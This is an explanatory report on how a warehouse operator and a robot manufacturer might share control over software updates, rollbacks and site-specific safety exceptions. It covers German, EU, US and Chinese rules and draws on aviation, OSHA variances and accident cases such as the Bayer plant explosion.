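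An employer who goes ahead without the works council's agreement, where it is required, risks a court order to stop. German labour courts generally expect agreement even in urgent cases and make an exception only for real emergencies. The operator can't sensibly call a meeting at midnight to decide whether a rollback counts as an emergency, but it can sign a works agreement in advance that lets the safety manager return to any version the council has already accepted, as long as somebody informs the council the next morning.

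In South Korea, Hyundai Motor's union tried to win a veto over robots by bargaining. It wrote to its members in January 2026 that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92 per cent of the union's 39,668 members backed a strike in June. The dispute was also about wages, bonuses and the retirement age. The union then held strikes totalling 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years.

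The August settlement gave the union much less than a veto. Management and the union agreed to share information openly on new projects and how they are carried out, and to respond jointly to changes in the industry, according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The company also agreed to create 500 technical jobs on its domestic production lines, which Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, presents as a response to fears of job losses. Neither account mentions a union veto. Members approved the deal with 61.55 per cent of the votes cast. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists the main points of conflict as pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, not robots, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes had to do with automation.

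Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and plans to use humanoids at its plant in Georgia from 2028, so one corporate group will be both manufacturer and operator. No independent customer will be able to refuse a bad version on the workers' behalf. The union bargained over whether robots would arrive and what would happen to jobs, not over which software version the robots would run. The promise to share information might cover software updates if both sides read it broadly, but nothing in the published terms would let the union reverse an update.

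### The case for each side

The manufacturer can see faults across more robots than any one customer can. Suppose it has 10,000 robots in service, working the same hours as this operator's 300. A fault that this operator sees about once every two days would appear about 17 times a day across the 10,000. The manufacturer could recognise a pattern while each customer still believed it had seen one odd incident.

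Security is another reason to give the manufacturer control. Attackers can study a published fix to find the vulnerability it closes, so robots without the fix become easier targets with each day of delay, and an intruder who gets into one robot may reach others on the same network. Letting customers choose their versions also adds testing work. If they could mix the last three releases of each of the control model, the navigation software and the fleet manager, engineers would have 27 combinations to test before each fix. A manufacturer that must answer for its updates under the new liability rules can reasonably ask for some control over which versions remain in use.

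The operator knows where temporary staff take shortcuts, which floor is slippery in winter and in which week it can't do without the robots. It is also the employer, so labour inspectors will usually start with the operator after an accident, and it has to tell its staff how the robots will behave. It can't do that if 300 robots change overnight without its consent. The manufacturer also has an incentive to avoid ordering a rollback, because doing so means admitting a fault to every customer. CrowdStrike, for example, gave its customers control over the timing of rule files only after the 2024 crash.

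Most of these arguments concern different decisions. The manufacturer has wider evidence, which is a good reason to let it stop a version everywhere, but not to let it start one in a warehouse it has never seen. The operator knows the site, which justifies a right to refuse a new version, but it can't judge from that knowledge whether attackers can break into the old one. Starting a version by mistake can injure someone, which is worse than the hours of work usually lost when one is stopped by mistake. Either party should therefore be able to stop a version on its own, but starting one should require both to agree.

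An exception is needed when attackers are already using a security hole. Leaving the old version in place is then the dangerous choice, so the operator should have only a short time to install the fix or disconnect the robots. The manufacturer's right to stop a version also needs limits, because it could otherwise halt a customer's fleet over an invoice dispute. If the manufacturer could halt robots remotely, anyone who stole its credentials could too. It is safer for the manufacturer to issue the instruction and the operator to carry it out, because someone on site can check that the robots won't block a fire exit.

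The alternative method of compliance is also worth borrowing from aviation. If the manufacturer demands a rollback because robots misbehave when they approach pallets from the walkway side, the operator might propose forbidding that approach instead. The manufacturer's safety engineer would have to accept the proposal in writing, as the FAA does for an airline.

### A rollback clause for 300 robots

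A clause for the hypothetical fleet could read as follows. The periods are proposals, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording to German, Ohio and California law.

1. **Stopping a version.** Either party may suspend a version at once, at any or all sites, if it reasonably believes that the version endangers people or security. A site manager may do so for that site. The suspending party gives its reasons in writing within 24 hours. The operator parks the robots. The manufacturer may not suspend a version because of a commercial dispute.
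2. **Rolling back.** The operator may return any robot to a supported version. The manufacturer may demand a rollback for reasons of safety or security, and the operator then carries it out before the robots resume work, or takes another measure that the manufacturer accepts in writing. The manufacturer supplies the signed files, and any permission to downgrade, within four hours of a request.
3. **Accepting updates.** No update installs itself. The manufacturer gives 14 days' notice of a functional update, with test results for each hardware revision, and the operator may refuse it. The manufacturer supplies security fixes separately. The operator may postpone a security fix for 14 days, or for 72 hours if attackers are using the hole. After that, it installs the fix or cuts the affected robots off from every network except the connection to the fleet manager.
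4. **Keeping old versions.** The manufacturer supports each version for 90 days after the operator's last robot has stopped using it. With every security release that blocks older versions, it supplies a repaired copy of the previous one. It supports model 4.1 on the 30 robots with older camera mounts until it has replaced the mounts or a later model has passed its tests on them.
5. **Restarting.** Robots resume work when the manufacturer has confirmed that their software versions work together, the fleet's safety manager has accepted the risk, and the site manager has told the staff on shift what has changed. A combination already in service on the same hardware elsewhere in the fleet needs no new confirmation from the manufacturer. The operator follows any works agreement at the German sites.
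6. **Public authorities.** An order from a court or regulator takes precedence over this clause. The party that receives one informs the other on the same day.
7. **Costs and disputes.** The parties decide who pays after the robots are safe. The manufacturer pays if its version caused the problem, and the operator pays if its own map or settings did. While an independent engineer examines a technical dispute, the robots stay parked or run a version that both parties accept. The operator's approval of an update does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for defects in it.

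Under the clause, the Ohio site manager who sees pallets swing across the walkway would suspend model 4.2 there, and the safety manager would extend the suspension to all 135 robots. The robots would stop even if the manufacturer's engineer blamed badly loaded pallets, because only one party has to call for a suspension. The operator would then ask to put model 4.1 on build 7.4.0, a combination nobody has tested with the newer camera mount. The manufacturer would have to confirm it before the robots restarted, so both parties would have a reason to run the trial straight away.

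If the manufacturer refuses or takes too long, the operator can do a full rollback, which needs no new confirmation because the other three warehouses already run that combination. If build 7.4.0 has blocked 7.3.1 for security reasons, the manufacturer should already have supplied a repaired copy. That copy is technically a new build, so the manufacturer would have to confirm that it works with the rest, which it could do when it supplies the copy.

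The fourth item will cost the manufacturer the most. If it releases a model every month, it would have to support about three older models besides the current one and test security fixes on all of them. It will probably charge for this, and an operator with 300 robots has less bargaining power than DHL with 7,500. Granting the right to stop a version costs the manufacturer much less. If the operator has to concede something, it could first shorten the 90 days to 45 and keep the right to stop a version on its own. That would still leave time for its 30-day review.

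## How do the rules differ between jurisdictions?

The hypothetical operator has two warehouses each in Germany, Ohio and California, so an update to its 300 robots falls under several sets of rules at once. The German rules will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed it. Manufacturers will have no overlap period in which they can choose between the two laws, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers.

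The Regulation applies to "machinery" and does not use the word "robot". *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) points out that robots normally meet the definition of machinery, which broadly means linked parts, at least one of them moving, with a drive system. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers of most machines can do this assessment themselves. For some riskier categories, they need a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation that an EU country has authorised.

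### When an update makes someone a manufacturer

An update can undermine that assessment, so the Regulation defines a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change, made after the machine's sale or first use, that is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" and creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. A change that raises a risk but needs only a warning sign or a lower speed is therefore not substantial.

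A company that makes a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties for the machine it changed. It must reassess the machine, prepare the technical documentation, declare on its "sole responsibility" that the machine complies, and keep the documents for ten years. These duties would be hard to meet for a warehouse operator whose own programmer made the change, because the original manufacturer has most of the safety calculations. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected". An integrator that resells robots could fall into that group.

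Much depends on what the manufacturer foresaw. According to a recital, the original risk assessment should cover the software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. Nobody can assess a control model that doesn't exist yet, but the manufacturer can assess limits that every later model must stay within, such as top speed, load and the directions from which a robot may approach a pallet. An update within those limits is foreseen in a meaningful sense. A promise in the manual of a better model every month seems too little, although the manufacturer could argue that it makes every future model "planned". No court can have settled the point, since the definition doesn't apply until January. An operator should ask for the assessed limits in writing when it buys the robots.

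### Two updates tested against the definition

Suppose the manufacturer fixes the route planner so that some robots use the next aisle instead of queuing at a crossing. Separately, an integrator adds an AI person detector that mutes the robots' laser scanners inside trailers, much as in NVIDIA's forklift design. The robots' manufacturer did not plan for the detector.

| Condition | Route-planning fix | Detector that mutes the scanner |
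|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen by the manufacturer | No, if the original assessment covered changes of route | Yes |
| New hazard or greater risk | Possibly, if more people use the other aisle | Yes, a robot could hit someone the detector misses |
| Needs protective devices that alter the safety control system | No | Yes, the cameras now help decide whether the robot stops |
| Needs measures for stability or strength | No, unless the new route has a ramp | No |
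| Substantial modification | No | Probably |

A loaded robot might tip over on the ramp. If preventing that required a counterweight, and the manufacturer had never considered slopes, even a route-planning fix could count as a substantial modification.

The definition also wouldn't cover the detector if the scanner stayed active and the detector could only trigger additional stops. The detector would still have a safety function, but it would normally reduce risk. A supplier that sells such software separately must still have it assessed, because the Regulation treats independently sold safety software as a product of its own.

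Two other requirements will affect change management on new robots. Control systems must prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazard. A supervisor should therefore be unable to raise the speed beyond what the scanner's monitored area allows, as was possible in an earlier example. The machine must also be able to show, at any time and in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. This makes the manufacturer legally responsible for part of the version record, in addition to a separate duty to keep logs.

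### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Regulation always requires a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems when built into a machine. It doesn't define "self-evolving". Nearly all trained models in use today are frozen, meaning their weights stay the same until somebody installs a new version. The rule covers only systems that ensure a safety function, so control model 4.2 is outside it however "self-evolving" is read, as long as the safety-related control system stays independent. It may, however, cover the person detector.

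Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that frozen models are covered because the law concerns learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. The recitals partly support this. They cite data dependency and opacity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network has both. They also exempt software only if it is incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", a phrase that fits a neural network poorly.

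TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the Regulation's AI requirements do not cover fully trained systems. This narrower reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" and matches DGUV technical guidance, which distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that continue. Both Intertek and TÜV AI.Lab have an interest in the question. Intertek sells assessments, and testing companies own TÜV AI.Lab, which used the narrower reading to argue that machinery also needed the EU's general AI law.

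The wording seems to favor the narrow reading, while the purpose seems to favor the wide one. Monthly retraining makes the choice harder. If software retrained a detector on the fleet's own recordings and installed each new version without anyone's approval, the system as a whole would be evolving by itself, even though each version was frozen. That description fits much less well if an engineer tests and approves each version.

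The dispute may make little difference for now to a detector sold separately. The Regulation lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" in a second group, whose manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards. These European standards give a presumption of compliance once the EU has published a reference to them. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, confirms that manufacturers must otherwise use a notified body. The detector therefore needs outside assessment on either reading unless a harmonised standard covers its neural network.

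This second group appears to cover only devices sold separately, so it may not include a detector built into a robot, and mobile robots as such are on neither list. If the group is read this narrowly, the robot's manufacturer could approve its own detector. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that companies must still assess risks against current technical standards while harmonised ones are missing.

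Official guidance hasn't resolved the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group had endorsed four chapters of an official guide, but the guide's editors had not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. None of the endorsed chapters covers substantial modification, and the guide won't be binding. A manufacturer that wants to sell a built-in detector in January would be prudent to use a notified body. That takes time and money, but a wrong guess could leave a whole series of robots without a valid CE mark.

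### The Digital Omnibus on AI

AI safety systems in machinery were also due to come under the main duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For high-risk systems, that law covers matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which few of the Act's provisions apply directly.

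The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. It adopts these detailed rules under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in other products.

Industry argues that two laws would otherwise regulate the same machine. The Omnibus cites this possible overlap and the need for simpler machinery rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The manufacturer of a robot with a built-in person detector could then put its evidence in one file. It may also rely on standards written for the AI Act until AI standards exist under machinery law.

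KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. In March, before the text was final, TÜV AI.Lab found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 product laws it examined, and only partial ones for machinery. It warned that leaving the AI Act would create a gap of five to ten years.

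If the Commission meets the 2028 deadline, most of that objection will no longer apply to machinery. But the deadline binds only the Commission, and manufacturers have nothing to comply with until the acts exist. Nothing in the amendments to machinery law would bring machines back under the AI Act if the Commission were late.

Workers have a more specific reason to object. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including a duty on employers to inform workers and their representatives before using it at work. The loss is smaller in Germany, where works councils have their own right to information, than in countries with weaker worker representation. The concern for consumers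 is that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, whereas the Commission's new rules for machinery must take the form of health and safety requirements.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The test is now the purpose that the provider gives the system, and a system meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, the test is whether the failure of a protective function could increase a risk. The two tests could give different results for a detector like NVIDIA's, which mutes a forklift's scanner so that the forklift can load faster. The detector should qualify under both because it also protects people, but a manufacturer might be tempted to describe it only as a way to avoid needless stops.

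### The United States and China

American law has no equivalent of the CE mark or of substantial modification for warehouse robots. OSHA has general rules, such as those on machine guarding, but no robot standard, so it relies on the general duty clause for most new robot hazards. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that it could feasibly have been reduced.

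A fault that first appears in a retrained model may fail the second of these tests. But the operator's change request for model 4.2 states that robots now approach some pallets from the walkway side, so the operator could hardly deny recognising that hazard. Leaving that line blank to avoid creating evidence would be a poor strategy, because the manufacturer's release notes or a voluntary standard such as R15.08 could also prove that the hazard was recognised, and staff would have had no warning.

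States may run their own workplace-safety programmes if these are at least as effective as the federal one. Ohio has no such programme for private employers, so federal OSHA covers the operator's two warehouses there. California has one and requires every employer to have a written injury and illness prevention programme. When new equipment, processes or procedures bring a new hazard into the workplace, the employer must inspect for it and train the staff. The approach from the walkway side would probably trigger both duties at the Californian sites.

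China regulates software updates much more closely for cars than for warehouse robots. Since 2022, carmakers have had to file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, and updates to automated driving functions need its approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that tightened these controls and barred carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has set requirements for software updates on new vehicle types since January 2026, much as R156 does elsewhere. For industrial robots, China's GB 11291 safety standards follow the international standard ISO 10218, which is also the basis for the American R15.06.

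The Chinese filing rules appear to cover only road vehicles, but similar filings for robots would give European and American authorities the record of versions they lack. Filing would delay each release. That delay would be bearable for a fleet that gets a new model every month, but waiting for approval each time might not be.

### Rules with a place and a date

An operator can put these differences into its machine-readable operating policy by giving each rule a place, a start date and a test for what it covers. The fleet manager checks the rules before it lets a robot install anything. Four entries might look like this.

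| Place | What the rule covers | In force from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Any change to a robot | 20 January 2027 | No installation until a named person has decided whether the change is a substantial modification |
| Germany | Robots first sold or used in the EU on or after that date | 20 January 2027 | Only versions within the limits the manufacturer assessed |
| California | Changes that bring a new hazard | Already in force | No installation until the site has inspected for the hazard and trained its staff |
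| Ohio and California | Changes to a safety function | Already in force, as company policy | No installation until an engineer has checked the change against R15.08 |

The fleet management software can't determine whether an update is substantial. It can only check that a qualified person has recorded a decision, with reasons, for that version and site. Each rule should also list the law or standard it is based on and the person responsible for keeping the rule up to date. An entry for the Commission's delegated acts could already have a review date in early 2028. How to combine a country's rules with a single site's is a separate question.

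Each robot needs a reliable way to identify its location. Satellite positioning works badly indoors, and a network address may belong to an office in another country, so the safest source is a site identifier that staff assign when the robot arrives. A robot without one should stay parked. Start dates for new rules also need to be applied in local time. When the new rules start at midnight in Germany, it is still 3 p.m. on 19 January in California, so a server using California time could approve German updates under the old rules for another nine hours.

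The second German rule depends on the individual robot's history, which is easy to lose. The European Union treats second-hand machinery from outside the EU as new to its market. If the operator ships ten used robots from Ohio to Germany in March 2027, those robots must meet the new Regulation, although identical robots that have worked in Germany since 2025 can stay in service under the old directive. The version record therefore needs another field for the date on which the robot was first sold or used in the EU, because the model number alone does not show which rules apply.

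### The update to 300 robots, before and after January

Control model 4.2 is due to go to 270 of the 300 robots, 90 in each of the three jurisdictions.

| Place | Until 19 January 2027 | From 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The employer must assess the change and decide whether it brings manufacturer's duties, with the help of a 2015 government paper | The same duty, but the Regulation's definition applies |
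| Ohio | General duty clause and voluntary standards | No change |
| California | State rules on inspection and training for new hazards, and voluntary standards | No change |

Installing 4.2 at the German sites before the deadline would gain little, because German law already requires employers to check whether a change to their equipment makes them manufacturers. The 2015 paper also covers new hazards and whether the existing protection is still sufficient. Compressing the staged release into a few days would add a real risk and save only a modest amount of paperwork.

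After 20 January, the walkway is the hard part of the decision. Suppose the manufacturer's original assessment assumed that robots would approach pallets only from the rack side. Model 4.2 then goes beyond what the manufacturer foresaw and creates a new hazard. Whether the update is a substantial modification depends on the protection this hazard requires. At the first German warehouse, the operator can forbid the new approach in the fleet manager, so the update is not substantial. At the second, the racking leaves no other way in, so the site needs a light curtain (a beam that detects people) wired into the robots' stopping system. That probably makes the update a substantial modification there.

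Under the Regulation, the duties fall on whoever "carries out" the modification. It is unclear who that is when a manufacturer supplies a model and an operator installs it along with a light curtain. The two should agree in their contract who will do the new assessment. The contract can't bind the authorities, but it gives the operator a claim to the technical documents if the authorities treat the operator as the manufacturer.

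In the meantime, the operator can release 4.2 in Ohio, at the first German warehouse, and in California once staff are trained. The fleet manager holds it back from the 45 robots at the second German warehouse. This is an ordinary staged release with a legal reason for one of the stages. As usual, the main drawback is that engineers must keep 4.1 working for longer.

Now suppose that in March the manufacturer offers a person detector that mutes the scanner. If the detector needs assessment by a notified body, the German sites may have to wait for months. American law doesn't require outside approval, so the operator could use it in Ohio immediately, but workers there would be relying on a safety function that nobody independent had examined. Waiting would leave workers with weaker protection if the detector is better than the scanner, although nobody can know that yet. A shadow run at the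 Ohio warehouses, in which the detector can't mute the scanner, would measure how often the detector misses someone and give the notified body figures from a working site.

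## How can one site depart from the fleet's rules?

A site exception is an authorised departure from the fleet's operating policy at one site, with conditions and an end date. Robots in one fleet may have to follow different rules because of the building as well as the law. Suppose one of the hypothetical operator's Californian warehouses has a sloping floor near its docks, an old aisle narrower than the rest, and a route that robots share with people walking to the canteen. Four of its 50 robots also have broken rear cameras, and the parts will take a week to arrive.

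Some exceptions make a rule stricter. On a downward slope of 3 per cent, gravity reduces the braking deceleration assumed earlier, 1.5 metres per second squared, by about 0.3. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second then needs nearly 1.4 metres to stop instead of 1.2. A local speed limit of 1.3 metres per second brings the stopping distance back below 1.2 metres.

Other exceptions loosen a rule. If the fleet's policy requires half a metre of clearance on each side, a robot 0.9 metres wide can't enter an aisle 1.8 metres wide unless someone permits a smaller gap. The robots with broken cameras also need permission to work if the policy requires every sensor to function.

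### Combining limits

A site can add a stricter limit without changing anyone else's if the fleet manager applies the lowest limit. Suppose the fleet's policy allows 2.0 metres per second, a state rule allows 1.6, and the site allows 1.2 on the canteen route. The robot then drives that route at no more than 1.2 metres per second.

The same method makes it impossible to loosen a rule by accident, because adding a number to a list can't raise the minimum.

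| Situation | Fleet limit | Legal limit | Site limit | Robot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site sets a stricter limit | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Site enters a limit above the legal one | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Site wants more than a stricter fleet limit allows | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fleet's safety manager raises the fleet limit for this site | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A site can have a looser rule only if someone with authority over the limit replaces that limit for the site, as in the last row. Nobody in the company can replace the legal limit.

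The strictest value applies, which is the lowest number for limits such as speed and the largest for clearances. A robot may enter only the areas that every rule permits. Together, these rules may leave a robot with no permitted route, as in the narrow aisle, and it should then stay out until a person decides. A tighter rule can also move a hazard elsewhere. If the site closes the canteen route to robots, more of them will use the next aisle, so somebody should check who walks there.

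*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such rules outside the robot's planning software, with a profile for each environment. An operator could then change a site's limits without retraining anything. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. It failed to block the other 3.8 per cent, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits in the safety-related control system as well.

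### Aviation's list of what may be broken

In principle, every item installed on an aircraft must work when it flies, because the aircraft has to match its certified design. The exceptions are in the airline's minimum equipment list, which names items that may be out of order for a limited time. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the example of de-icing equipment, which an aircraft doesn't need on a flight that avoids icing conditions.

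A board of specialists works from the manufacturer's proposal to write a master list of the equipment each type of aircraft may fly without. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA must approve every change before it takes effect. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

Each entry gives the number of units installed, the number that must work before departure, and the conditions for flying without the rest. For example, mechanics may have to lock a valve shut, or a dispatcher may have to plan a different route because a satellite navigation unit has failed. The FAA does not accept vague conditions, such as a requirement to use "alternate procedures". An acceptable condition would be specific, such as a requirement to fly below about 24,000 feet.

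The list also sets a deadline for each repair. The day on which someone records the fault doesn't count towards the limits in days.

| Repair category | Time allowed | Deadline for a fault recorded on 26 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set individually for the item | Depends on the entry |
| B | 3 calendar days | End of 29 January |
| C | 10 calendar days | End of 5 February |
| D | 120 calendar days | End of 26 May |

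After the deadline, the aircraft can't fly until the airline repairs the item, unless the airline has an extension. The list can also allow an aircraft to fly to a place where mechanics can repair it, like the ferry flights permitted during the A320 rollback.

A robot manufacturer could write a master list for each model. It might allow three days to repair a broken warning light, ten for a rear camera and 120 for a status display. It would leave out the safety scanner, so a robot with a faulty scanner would always stop work. Without a regulator to approve the list, the operator's safety manager would have to check that it wasn't too generous. The list also covers only things that somebody will repair, so it wouldn't cover the slope or the narrow aisle, which may last as long as the building.

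### Variances and bypasses

American workplace law sets a harder test for lasting departures. A variance is OSHA's permission to depart from one of its standards under stated conditions. To get a permanent variance, an employer must prove that its alternative protects workers at least as well as the standard would, according to OSHA's *Variance Program Directive Guidance*. Being unable to afford compliance is not a valid reason for a variance.

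A temporary variance gives an employer more time to meet a new standard, for instance when equipment is unavailable. OSHA's *Section 6*, which reproduces part of the governing statute, limits the variance to one year and allows at most two renewals. The employer must apply for each renewal at least 90 days before the variance expires.

OSHA usually takes about a year to grant a variance, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, although an interim order can allow the alternative sooner. Employers must post information about the application at the workplace and tell workers that they may request a hearing. A variance applies only to the employers and workplaces it specifies, and OSHA later inspects to check whether the employer is meeting the conditions.

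Robot operators will rarely need a variance from OSHA, because it has no robot standard. But OSHA's test for a variance, whether the alternative is at least as safe as the rule, would suit the narrow aisle. If the site keeps people out of the aisle whenever a robot is inside, a clearance of 40 centimetres may be at least as safe as 50 centimetres with pedestrians nearby. The four broken cameras need a different test, closer to aviation's, in which the operator accepts a small extra risk for a few days.

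Process plants need much faster decisions when an interlock, an automatic function that blocks a dangerous action, gets in the way of a start-up or repair. The control system at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, displayed the status of every safety interlock on a colour-coded screen. Bypassing one required a password that control-room operators were not supposed to have. Unlike a variance, which involves an outside agency, this control depended entirely on the plant's own supervisors.

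### How a bypass became routine

Two employees died after an explosion at the Bayer plant on 28 August 2008. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), partly attributes the explosion to a heater that was too weak.

The vessel that exploded was used to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough, because methomyl entering a cooler vessel can build up and then react all at once. The solvent was supposed to reach 135°C, but operators told investigators that the heater reached only about 130°C. Some of them therefore bypassed the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and opened the valve by hand. The heat of the reaction then warmed the solvent the rest of the way.

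This had worked in earlier start-ups. The board's chairman, John Bresland, told a congressional committee that the practice was "longstanding" and that Bayer's managers and engineers knew about it (CSB, 2009). Supervisors also commonly left the system logged in under their passwords during start-ups, so operators could bypass safety systems without asking them.

In August 2008, while restarting the unit after a long shutdown, the staff bypassed the temperature interlock again, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with hot solvent first. A second interlock should have kept the valve shut until liquid was circulating, but programmers upgrading the control system had left it bypassed. Fourteen hours after the feed began, the contents were still no warmer than 65°C. Concentrated methomyl had accumulated, and that night it decomposed out of control.

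The CSB also blames inadequate training, faulty equipment and a poor safety review before the restart, so the old habit was only one of several causes. But the bypass had been tolerable only while the vessel held plenty of nearly hot solvent. The operators had learned from past success that they could ignore the interlock, but not which conditions had made that safe. A larger heater, or a properly assessed lower temperature limit, would have removed the reason for the bypass.

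### A record for each exception

An exception record should therefore list the conditions that make the departure acceptable. EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) sets out a format for European master lists, with columns for the item, the repair interval, the number installed, the number required, and any remarks. These columns are a good start, but a robot operator needs a few more fields. The record for the four robots with broken cameras might look like this.

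| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Every robot must have a working rear camera |
| Scope | Four robots, listed by serial number, at this warehouse only |
| Reason | The cameras have failed and the parts will arrive in a week |
| Hazard assessment | The camera detects raised forks and overhanging loads behind the robot, which the scanner near the floor misses |
| Compensating measure | The fleet manager assigns only routes that need no reversing. Staff walk behind a stuck robot before they back it out |
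| Depends on | Control model 4.1, under which a stuck robot stays put and waits for help |
| Approver | Site manager, using the fleet's approved equipment list |
| Expiry | Ten days after the day of discovery |
| Return to the default | The robots finish their current jobs, go to a parking area and get no new work |

The last field takes effect automatically. If the parts are late, the site manager has to ask for an extension or do without the four robots. With only an email reminder, the robots would keep working.

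An exception should expire automatically only if it loosens a rule. If the limit of 1.2 metres per second on the canteen route expired automatically, the robots would speed up on that date even if people still walked there. An exception that tightens a rule should stay in force until a person removes it, and its end date should trigger a review.

Time limits also keep the number of open exceptions down. On average, that number is the rate at which sites open exceptions multiplied by how long they last. If each of the operator's six sites opens two a month and they last ten days, about four are open across the fleet at any time. If they last six months, about 72 are open, or 12 at each site. Twelve exceptions form 66 pairs, and an engineer who assessed each exception separately may never have considered any of those pairs. For example, one exception might allow a robot with no rear camera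 and another might allow a narrow aisle. Each might be acceptable alone, but using that robot in that aisle probably would not be.

A sensible limit for a site's temporary exception would be two renewals, the maximum OSHA allows for its temporary variances. After that, the operator has to fix the cause of the exception, change the fleet's rule, or adopt a permanent site rule that has passed the full change procedure. If five of the six warehouses ask for the same exception, the fleet's rule is probably wrong.

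### Exceptions that an update erases

A recorded exception can still be lost from the machines. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes how this happened on a railway in Wales in October 2017. A control centre there sends speed limits by radio to a screen in the driver's cab. Seven temporary limits slowed trains so that people at level crossings had enough time to see them coming.

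The signalling computer restarted automatically one evening after a conflict between two trains' permissions to move. It kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but it had to reload temporary ones from another computer. The reload failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The control centre's display still held the old data and showed all seven limits in force, so staff let trains run. Three trains passed the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h without anyone being hurt, and its driver reported a fault.

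All seven limits were set between 2014 and 2016, although such limits should not normally last more than six months. RAIB does not treat their age as a cause, because the system should have protected them however old they were. But if the railway had made them permanent, they would have been in the memory that survived.

The same thing could happen at the Californian warehouse when it moves to fleet manager 12. Suppose the installer loads the fleet's standard settings and the site's limit of 1.2 metres per second disappears. The robots can then travel at up to the invented legal limit of 1.6, and no alarm sounds because that is a valid speed. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, their stopping distance on the canteen route grows from 0.84 to 1.33 metres. At a doorway where a person comes into view one metre ahead, a robot could no longer stop in time.

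Control model 4.2 would cause a different problem for the four robots with broken cameras. Their exception would stay in force after the update, but robots running 4.2 reverse when stuck, and these four can't see a raised fork behind them. The hazard assessment made for 4.1 would therefore be wrong. Since the record lists the model the assessment depends on, the fleet manager can hold the update back from those robots or park them until someone has reassessed the exception.

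Before any update or rollback, the operator should export the open exceptions and check which ones depend on something that will change. Afterwards, the nightly comparison of approved and reported states should reveal a missing limit. One robot should also drive through each affected zone while someone measures its speed, because the fleet manager's display may be wrong, as the railway's display in Wales was. Railway staff there now use a separate data logger to check the limits after a restart, and they confirm every day that trains are receiving them. Checking 12 exceptions at 15 minutes each would take three hours per site, which is another reason to have fewer of them.

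### Central approval or local discretion

The case for central approval is that people at a site get used to its shortcuts and feel pressure to ship orders. Managers at Bayer knew about the bypass, so a local manager's signature alone might have changed little. A central safety team can also compare sites and notice when one keeps renewing the same exception.

But that team may never have seen the aisle in question. It can also be slow, and a supervisor may then be tempted to let a robot with a broken camera run without recording the exception or setting conditions and an end date for it.

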